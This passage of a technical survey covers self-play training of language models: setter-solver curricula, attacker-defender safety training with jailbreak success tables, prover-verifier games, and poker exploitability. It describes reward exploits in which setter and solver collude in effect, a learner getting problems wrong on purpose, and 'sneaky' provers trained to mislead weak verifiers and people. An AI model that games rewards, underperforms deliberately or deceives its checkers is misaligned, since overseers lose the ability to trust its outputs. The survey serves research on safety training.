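This gives 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 if it succeeds half the time. Problems that the solver only sometimes gets right are useful because, as in self-play on games, it learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. A right-or-wrong result with success rate s has variance s(1 − s), which is zero when s is 0 or 1 and largest when s is one half.

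Other systems reward the setter differently. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives it a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives it a reward of 1 whenever the solver's attempts include both successes and failures. A purely adversarial setter would receive 1 − s in every case.

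| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R-Zero** | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Absolute Zero** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Self-Questioning** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Purely adversarial** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost always gets wrong, although they say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

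The adversarial setter gets the most reward for questions that nobody can answer, such as an unsolved problem or a puzzle with contradictory clues. The solver fails every time and has nothing to learn from. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) considers rewarding difficulty but rejects it for this reason. Its solver predicts sequences of bytes, and a setter can make any sequence harder by inserting random bytes. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 8 bits on each random byte, so more training can't bring the solver's loss below that.

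R-Zero's reward only partly aligns the players' interests. Both players' rewards rise when the solver improves from 10% to 50% on a question, but when it improves from 50% to 90%, the solver's reward rises and the setter's falls. The game is therefore general-sum, and the guarantees for zero-sum games don't apply.

This game can reach a fixed point in very different situations. The solver may have mastered every question the setter can write, so the setter earns 0 whatever it asks. Or the solver may be stuck at 50% accuracy, either because the questions are at the limit of its ability or because the setter keeps asking whether a hidden coin landed heads. The coin questions earn the setter its full reward, and neither player can gain by changing strategy, but the solver learns nothing.

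### Checking answers by running code

In Absolute Zero, one model both sets and solves the tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The setter usually writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system rejects programs that crash, use blocked packages or give different results when run twice. Training starts from a single example program that returns its input unchanged.

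Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7B version, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the 14B version. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 16.0 to 19.2.

Absolute Zero's 7B coder model finished 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best model trained on curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it reached 46.8 with self-set tasks, slightly below the 48.6 that Open-Reasoner-Zero reached with 57,000 curated problems.

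### Checking answers by agreement

Python can't check every mathematics question, so R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The setter writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question if three to seven answers match the most common one, then trains the solver to give that answer. The setter and solver start as copies of the same model, and the system freezes one while it trains the other.

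Asking the setter for the answer wouldn't solve the problem. As Chen and colleagues point out, both players usually come from the same model, so the setter's answer is no more trustworthy than the solver's.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 48.6 to 53.7. On three tests of general reasoning, the 4B model's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2 and the 8B model's from 32.0 to 34.5. Huang and colleagues also trained the same two models with Absolute Zero, and they averaged 46.4 and 52.7 in mathematics. Absolute Zero's exact answers gave it no visible advantage in mathematics, though it had practised on code and R-Zero on mathematics.

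Chen and colleagues also use the most common answer for arithmetic and algebra, with one model in both roles. For programming, the setter writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A control run that rewarded the solver only for using the right answer format reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so learning the format could explain about 11 of the 16 points gained in algebra. Chen and colleagues report each run's best test score over 100 steps, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen when to stop without looking at the test.

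### Problems that come with hints

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have the setter write a whole environment, which is a program that responds to a series of actions and scores the result. The environment may be a puzzle game or a set of simulated software tools. The same model plays both roles, as it also does in Language Self-Play, a 2025 system by Kuba and colleagues. For each environment, the setter writes a hint, and the solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The hint-based regret is

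regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

In one generated task, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. Regret should be zero if a task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver has mastered it.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the setter is rewarded only for regret, then at any equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the solver does as well as it can on every valid environment. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the solver's return to exactly the best it could get without one, and that a single policy can learn to reach that return on every environment without hints. If any regret remained on the environments in use, the solver could gain by learning the hinted behaviour, and if any remained on another environment, the setter could gain by switching to it.

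The theorem doesn't cover the reward used in training, which gives regret a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on difficulty, and the setter gets all of it when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time. A game of pure luck with even odds has no regret but still earns the setter 0.6. An environment that the solver always loses without the hint and always wins with it earns only 0.4, if the difficulty term is zero at a win rate of zero. The setter could therefore settle on games of luck while the solver stayed weak everywhere else.

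SPADE raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average on eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, while training on a fixed collection of 400 hand-built environments raised it to 53.0. SPADE's lead over the fixed collection was 1.6 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. About four fifths of the 30B model's gain came from four of the benchmarks, which were sets of generated puzzles and the tests most similar to its training games. Its scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point. Separate training on simulated tools raised the 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9.

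### Starting from random weights

The systems above start from models already trained on a large part of the web. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiment, the setter and the solver both start from random weights, and each has fewer than 25 million parameters. The setter writes short programs in a minimal language in which every program runs. The programs print bytes, and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it. The labels can't be wrong, because they are the bytes the program prints.

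To avoid rewarding random bytes, the setter's reward measures whether a sequence fits what the solver has been learning:

reward = |(gradient of the loss on the sequence) · (scaled change in the solver's weights since halfway through training so far)|

The gradient shows how the weights should change to predict the sequence better. It is close to zero for a sequence the solver already predicts well. For random bytes, it should point in directions unrelated to the solver's progress, so the product should again be small. But the formula ignores the sign of the product, so a sequence can also get a high reward if recent training made the solver worse at predicting it. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale.

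With more self-play, the solver became better at predicting text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Its loss L followed a power law in computing power C, L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), where E, A and α are fitted constants. Solvers trained on randomly sampled programs improved much more slowly. The setter found a program for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average.

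A hand-designed source of grammar-like sequences worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. Cowsik and colleagues also used some natural data, choosing the training settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA. The results concern general patterns such as copying and counting, not facts about the world, which these small models can't learn from abstract programs.

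### How both players can be paid for nothing

The setter and solver can both earn rewards while the solver learns nothing useful. This is collusion in effect, even if neither policy represents a plan to cooperate. The examples below follow from the reward formulas and don't come from training runs.

Agreement among the solver's answers is the easiest check to exploit. Suppose R-Zero's setter asks a meaningless yes-or-no question and the solver answers at random. Among ten answers, the more common one appears 6.2 times on average, so the setter's average reward is about 0.75 out of 1. The question passes the filter 89% of the time, and the solver is then rewarded for repeating whichever answer happened to be more common.

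Agreement can also turn an occasional mistake into a fixed one. If the solver gives a particular wrong answer six times in ten and the right one three times, the setter gets a reward of 0.8 and the solver trains on the wrong answer. Once the solver gives that answer every time, the question no longer passes the filter, so later rounds won't correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues warn of this risk, and one of their samples shows how it could happen. The setter's problem is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver rounds 3.69 down to 3 and answers 235. If most of its attempts do the same, training treats 235 as the correct answer.

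Tests written by the setter have a different weakness. The setter could write four correct tests and one with the wrong expected output. A correct program would pass four of the five tests and earn the solver 0.8, while the setter would earn 1 every time. Unless the solver can guess the incorrect output that the fifth test expects, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Running code prevents wrong answers but not worthless tasks. For example, a program could put its input through a long chain of arithmetic and report only whether the result is odd or even. Python can check the answer, but a solver that can't follow the arithmetic will guess correctly half the time. In Absolute Zero, the setter would earn a reward of about 0.5 for this task. Code can also run without errors but implement the wrong game, so Li and colleagues check each game against a second program.

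A text corpus can supply answers from outside the model. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes SPICE, in which the setter writes questions from retrieved passages. But a passage may be wrong, or the setter may ask about a detail that nobody could work out without reading the passage. SPADE also gives its setter documents, but only as inspiration, and the setter still writes the code that scores the solver. The setter could write a game that hides a prize behind one of two doors and names the correct door in the hint. The solver would win half the time without the hint and always with it, so the setter would earn the full difficulty reward plus a reward for regret. SPADE tells the setter to write single-turn puzzles that random guessing solves less than 1% of the time, which would rule out this game if the setter followed the instruction.

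If a single learner were trained on the sum of both rewards, it could increase its total reward by getting some problems wrong on purpose. Under R-Zero's formula, always answering correctly would give the setter 0 and the solver 1, for a total of 1, while answering correctly half the time would give them 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The systems avoid this incentive by training each role only on its own reward. But when both roles share weights, an update to the setter also changes how the solver behaves.

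### Does training the setter help?

A model can write practice problems without any training for that role. Several studies therefore include a run in which only the solver learns. (These scores come from different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

| System and model | Before training | Only the solver learns | Both learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
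| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

Training the setter helped in every row, but in four of the six, most of the gain came without training it. The difference in multiplication is smaller than the variation between runs, and the programming test had only 123 problems, so the 4.8-point difference there is about six problems. The clearest benefit is for R-Zero's 4B model, where training the setter added 4.9 of the 7.4 points gained.

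SPADE reports no run that isolates this effect. When Liu and colleagues removed both the setter's training and its memory of past environments, the 30B model's best average was 40.5, almost ten points below its score before any training. Training on a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, raised the average to 53.0, compared with 58.3 for the full system.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the setter more directly by saving programs from different stages of its training and using each collection to train a new solver from scratch. Solvers trained on programs from later stages were better at predicting text, audio and images, so the setter had learned to write more useful data.

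### Why progress stops

More rounds don't always help. R-Zero's 0.6B model peaked after the first round and then got worse, while the 4B model improved for three rounds before its score fell sharply. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found that systems normally collapse when they don't filter their training data or tie their rewards to something outside the model.

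In R-Zero, removing the filter, which requires three to seven answers to agree, lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and its general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. (The full system's mathematics average is slightly higher in the main results.) The filter removes many confusing questions as well as easy ones, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the solver gives six times in ten.

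Adding more solvers is another possible remedy. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) extends R-Zero's reward with a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. The bonus would expose mistakes that only some versions make, but not those they all share.

Setters also tend to write repetitive questions. R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it, so if 40% of the questions are near-copies of each other, each one loses 0.4. Removing this penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. But *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that such a penalty misses repetition when the setter returns to an old topic in a later batch, or asks for the same reasoning in new words, such as by changing a problem about trains into one about buses. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*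 (2026) finds that the variety of R-Zero's questions stops growing early, at about the time the solver's progress levels off, and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this.

Showing the setter outside material or its own past work can help. When Zhao and colleagues removed past tasks from the setter's prompt, Absolute Zero's average fell from 46.8 to 43.8. In SPADE, 100 environments written with a text corpus were about as varied as 68 completely different ones, compared with 4 when the setter had no corpus. Without the corpus, the setter at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and the solver's best average was 53.5, compared with 58.3 with the corpus.

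But variety alone didn't make the problems useful. The SPADE run without setter training or memory still used the corpus, and its environments were as varied as the full system's, yet it left the model worse than before training. The full system kept more of its problems at a suitable difficulty, though by the end of training the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time on only about a third of the environments.

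## What happens when two models with opposed rewards are trained together?

A setter rewarded for posing moderately hard problems benefits when a weak solver improves. In safety training, the two models' rewards conflict more directly. An attacker model writes prompts designed to make a defender model either help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

Developers usually train the attacker and the defender in turns. They collect prompts that get past a model's safety training, train the model to resist them, and then search for new ones. The defender therefore trains on attacks against an older version of itself, and the attacker trains against a fixed target. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker trained against a fixed target used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks.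 When the defender learned at the same time, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Separate models and swapped rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate models together and update both at every step. Their method, AdvGame, starts from a seed request with a known label, harmful or benign:

1. The attacker sees the seed and its label, and writes two new versions of the request.
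2. A judge model checks that each version still asks for the same thing. A version that doesn't loses to one that does.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and writes two replies to it.
4. The judge picks the better reply. For a benign seed this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed it is the better deflection, a reply that offers safe, related information and leaves out the harmful details.
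5. The judge compares the winning replies to the two prompts by the opposite standard, to decide which prompt was the better attack.
6. Both models learn from these winners and losers through a preference-based loss with a KL penalty.

The attacker therefore wins by getting help with a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues could have simply reversed the defender's reward, which would make the game zero-sum. The trouble is gibberish. Suppose a harmful request can get three kinds of reply, scored out of 10:

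| Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gets the same reward for confusing the defender as for obtaining harmful help, and confusing the defender is probably easier. The defender would then train mostly against confusing prompts.

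Paulus and colleagues also reject shared weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe. One network with two opposed goals might also learn to refuse the attacker's role. The safety-trained Llama model already refused that role, so they started the Llama attacker from a version with the safety training removed. These are arguments rather than experimental findings, since none of their experiments changes only the payoff or only whether weights are shared.

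The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The first three rows give the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply. HarmBench's attacks were developed against other models, and DAN's are role-play prompts that people have used on chatbots. The fourth row gives the share of harmless prompts written to look like attacks that the model answered, and Arena-Hard measures general usefulness.

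| | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless lookalikes answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

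The Qwen model became much safer with little downside. The Llama model remained vulnerable to role-play prompts and stopped answering almost a third of the harmless prompts that look harmful. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the Llama attacker, which was less able to write such prompts and so gave the defender less training on them.

A low attack success rate isn't enough by itself, because the model may also fail to answer harmless prompts. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) also sets an attacker against a defender. When Paulus and colleagues tested its released Llama-3 model, only 0.1% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, but the model answered 11.2% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard.

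The improvement on Qwen owes less to the contest than the name AdvGame suggests. Paulus and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety game | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
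| Latest weights generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

An attacker that never got better at attacking still produced most of the gain. Having the judge compare replies side by side mattered more, as did generating the prompts and replies with a slow-moving average of each model's weights. Without that average, the defender did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

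### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for a harmless reply, and more points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one. It loses points in the opposite cases. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. Each role reasons in private before it writes. The system normalises rewards separately for each role, much as SPIRAL does for each seat in a board game.

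The gibberish objection applies only partly to this payoff. If the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker gains by causing gibberish on a harmful prompt. On a benign prompt, gibberish would earn the defender the full reward, so the attacker would gain nothing by causing it.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the moving opponent adds by also training a defender on a fixed set of attacks. In some runs they mixed in ordinary conversations written by the model itself:

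| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

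Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training seeds. When conversations were mixed into training, self-play made no difference on DAN. The model stayed useful because of the conversations rather than self-play, but adding them also undid some of self-play's safety gains.

Liu and colleagues' Llama model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the one Paulus and colleagues trained with the same public code answered 72.8%. The Llama comparison above may therefore understate how useful a model remains after Self-RedTeam training.

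### What the equilibrium proofs assume

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. In their theorem, an unsafe reply is worth −1 to the defender and any safe reply, including a refusal, is worth at least 0. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would get −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, and the policies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

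This argument assumes that the judge is always right, that the attacker can send any prompt, and that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. But a language model usually samples its replies, and in that case the argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose no reply to prompt h is worth more than 0, but an excellent reply to prompt b is worth 1. The attacker always sends h. The defender refuses h, and would answer b with the excellent reply half the time and an unsafe one the other half. This is an equilibrium even though half the replies to b would be unsafe, because the attacker wouldn't gain by switching to b, and the defender wouldn't gain by improving its replies to a prompt the attacker never sends.

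A defender that refuses everything is also in equilibrium with that attacker, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. Self-RedTeam addresses this by giving the attacker benign seeds as well as harmful ones and rewarding it for keeping their meaning. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on which policies are allowed, and write that the theorem still applies. But the proof requires that the attacker can send the same prompt every time, and a requirement to write benign prompts could prevent that.

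Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium. The KL penalty gives the defender a single best distribution of replies to each prompt, whatever the attacker does, and so the attacker also has a single best distribution of attacks. This argument holds only if the defender knows the original seed and its label. Paulus and colleagues point out that the real defender has to guess them from the prompt.

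Suppose some harmful seeds and some benign ones lead to the same question, and the defender earns 1 for answering when the seed is benign or deflecting when it is harmful, and 0 otherwise. If 20% of the seeds behind the question are harmful, answering earns 0.8 on average and deflecting earns 0.2. If 80% are harmful, the values are reversed. The defender can't tell from the question which kind of seed produced it, so the harmful and benign cases share an information set, and the defender's best reply depends on how the attacker mixes them. The argument for a single equilibrium therefore fails.

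Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues claim that their two-player method does converge to a Nash equilibrium "under mild assumptions". In their method, an adversary writes prompts that expose a model's weaknesses, and the model improves on them using a reward model's feedback. They also report that the method produces policies that generalize better. Any proof of convergence has to rule out the cycles that can arise when each player best-responds to the other. To apply to a trained model, it would also have to cover networks that learn from sampled text.

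### Attackers the defender hasn't met

After training, Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defender against its training partner and against three automated attack methods that adapt to the model they target. Two of these write readable prompts, and the third uses the defender's weights to search for unreadable ones.

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
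| Readable prompts (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Readable prompts (TAP) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Unreadable text (GCG) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Robustness carried over well to other readable attacks but less well to unreadable ones, where AdvGame was no better than Self-RedTeam. The KL penalty keeps the AdvGame attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, so the defender trains only on prompts of that kind.

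Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, and it also leaves models vulnerable in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests with an attacker that plans over several turns. The attacker succeeded on 88% of the requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 80% after training, a difference of four requests. For the 14B model, the rate fell from 76% to 66%. *MAGIC*, a related method, trains its attacker to rewrite a request repeatedly while the defender learns to recognise and refuse the rewritten versions.

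A stricter test than any of these would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch, with no limit on how the attacker writes.

### A verifier that moves first

Freezing the defender matches practice, where a company releases a model and attackers then study it. This is a leader-follower game in which the company leads. Committing to a mixed strategy doesn't hurt the leader in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game such as AdvGame, the best policy to commit to may differ from the leader's Nash equilibrium policy.

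Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use a leader-follower game to make solutions easier to check. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a small model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, while a sneaky prover is rewarded for convincing but incorrect ones.

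The verifier moves first because it has to catch mistakes that no prover has made yet. If it moved second, it could reject the sneaky prover's current incorrect solutions and still accept later ones. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this verifier-leading game has an equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted.

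In practice they approximate this in rounds, each time training a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all earlier provers and then training the prover against it. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimized solutions. Training with the game kept solutions as easy to judge as they had been before training, but improved the prover's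 accuracy only half as much, to about 60% rather than about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch over the rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The training therefore produces a model that is good at misleading people as well as one that is easy to check.

Kirchner and colleagues ran a stricter test that the attacker-defender studies lack. They froze verifiers from different rounds and trained new, purely sneaky provers against them, some with different reward formulas. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. After the first round of the game, none of the new provers beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Some still beat verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round.

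### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The legibility tax may arise because a model has to work out the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate these two tasks. They train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so its training reward penalizes making wrong answers convincing.

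On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the solver with its translator 56.9%, and a single model trained by the ordinary game 22.3%. The single model may have done worse partly because it had no space to reason before it wrote its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They saw the translator's text become shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people could check it more accurately.

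Kim and Lee also prove an equilibrium result, but the proof relies on a verifier that can already classify every solution correctly. Such a verifier wouldn't need clearer solutions. The theorem describes an ideal outcome but doesn't explain how clearer solutions could help a weak verifier.

The practical rewards don't match the theory closely either. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem requires every solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any solution that doesn't. The reward that worked best in their experiments breaks this rule by giving −1 to every solution with a below-average verifier score. Training went less well with a reward that followed the rule more closely. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

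### Replying to an answer already on the table

The same idea of moving in turn can replace simultaneous play in the preference game. In the method of Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a leader policy π answers the prompt, and a follower policy ω sees that answer before giving its own. Without KL penalties, the objective is

max over π of [min over ω of average P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y from π(· | x) and y′ from ω(· | x, y)

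The leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the follower sees the answer itself and not just the leader's probabilities, so there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes. The solution is unique if both players have KL penalties and the reference policy gives every answer some probability.

In the earlier example with three types of people, y₂ beats y₁ 65% of the time, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ 67.5% of the time. The Nash equilibrium guarantees winning half the time, but a leader whose answer is visible can't match that. Against the follower's best reply, the leader wins 35% of the time with y₁ and 32.5% with y₂ or y₃, so it always gives y₁. The follower replies with y₂. If the follower then treats y₂ as the answer to beat, it gives y₃, and then y₁ again. A user who dislikes the first answer therefore sees every reasonable alternative within two more tries.

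Pásztor and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters this way. The leader did about as well as a policy trained towards the Nash equilibrium, and the follower's revisions consistently beat both that policy and one trained with RLHF. The follower could also improve answers from models it hadn't trained with, but every revision requires generating at least two answers.

### When one side wins every time

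An attacker that always fails has little to learn from. In Self-RedTeam, the defender's replies were harmless nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, so almost every attack earned the same reward for harmfulness. The remaining differences in reward came mostly from refusals, formatting and whether the attacker had kept the seed's meaning. AdvGame's judge avoids exact ties by comparing two prompts and choosing the better attack, even when both fail. But if the two replies are equally safe, the judge's choice may be mostly noise.

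The defender can also win by refusing so much that it becomes useless. Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame on Llama with individual scores instead of comparisons. HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, but it answered 45.6% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Such a defender is a poor training partner, since it may refuse an attack simply because it refuses most requests that look suspicious.

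The clearest evidence on how the balance of ability matters comes from prover-verifier training, where Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, it was apparently too weak to check the solutions, and training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When it had as much compute as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust from round to round, and the provers' solutions were accurate but again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. The game worked as intended when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

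## How exploitable is a language model that picks its actions naively?

Naive action selection is one source of the predictable habits that an attacker looks for when studying a finished model. A naive player takes the action that looks best for its current hand or state, without deliberately randomising or considering what the action reveals. This does no harm in chess, where a player who judged every position perfectly would never need to randomise. But Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that optimal play in games with hidden information, such as poker, often has to be random. For example, a poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals that the cards are strong by betting.

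### One missing bluff

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips if there was a bet and a call, and 1 chip otherwise.

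At equilibrium the second player plays like this:

| Second player's card | After a check | After a bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | Bet one time in three | Fold |
| **Queen** | Check | Call one time in three |
| **King** | Bet | Call |

Betting with the Jack is a bluff, and the second player bluffs at a rate that makes calling and folding equally good for a first player with a Queen. Suppose the first player checks the Queen and the second player bets. The second player bets every King but only a third of Jacks, so the bet comes from a Jack one time in four. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages −1, the same as folding.

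Now suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the table. The first player's best results are:

| First player's card | Against the equilibrium policy | Against the policy without the bluff |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | −1 | −1 |
| **Queen** | −1/3 | 0 |
| **King** | +7/6 | +7/6 |
| **Average** | −1/18 | +1/18 |

- With a Jack, checking and then folding loses 1. Betting averages 0 against a Queen, which folds two times in three, and loses 2 to a King, so it also averages −1. The bluff makes no difference because the second player can't hold the Jack.
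- With a Queen, the first player checks and folds to a bet, which loses 1 against a King. Against a Jack, the equilibrium player checks two times in three, which gives the first player 1, and bluffs the rest of the time, which costs 1. That averages 1/3 against a Jack and −1/3 overall. Without the bluff, the first player always wins 1 from a Jack, and the overall average rises to 0.
- With a King, betting wins 1 from a Jack, which folds, and an average of 4/3 from a Queen, or 7/6 overall. Checking is just as good against the equilibrium player, who sometimes bluffs into the King. Without the bluff, checking earns only 1, so the first player should bet.

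The exploitability of the second player's policy (its extra loss to the best opponent) is therefore 1/18 + 1/18 = 1/9 chip per hand. The first player can win this extra amount simply by folding the Queen to every bet and always betting the King.

### Value errors and frequency errors

A naive player has no obvious reason to bluff when bluffing and checking have the same expected payoff. This happens in one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, where the first player checks every card, then answers a bet by folding the Jack, calling with the Queen one time in three and always calling with the King. If the second player bluffs with the Jack, the average payoff is 0 against the Queen and −2 against the King, or −1 overall. Checking with the Jack also gives −1. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* that the actions a player mixes between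 at equilibrium always have equal expected payoffs, because otherwise the player would shift probability towards the better one.

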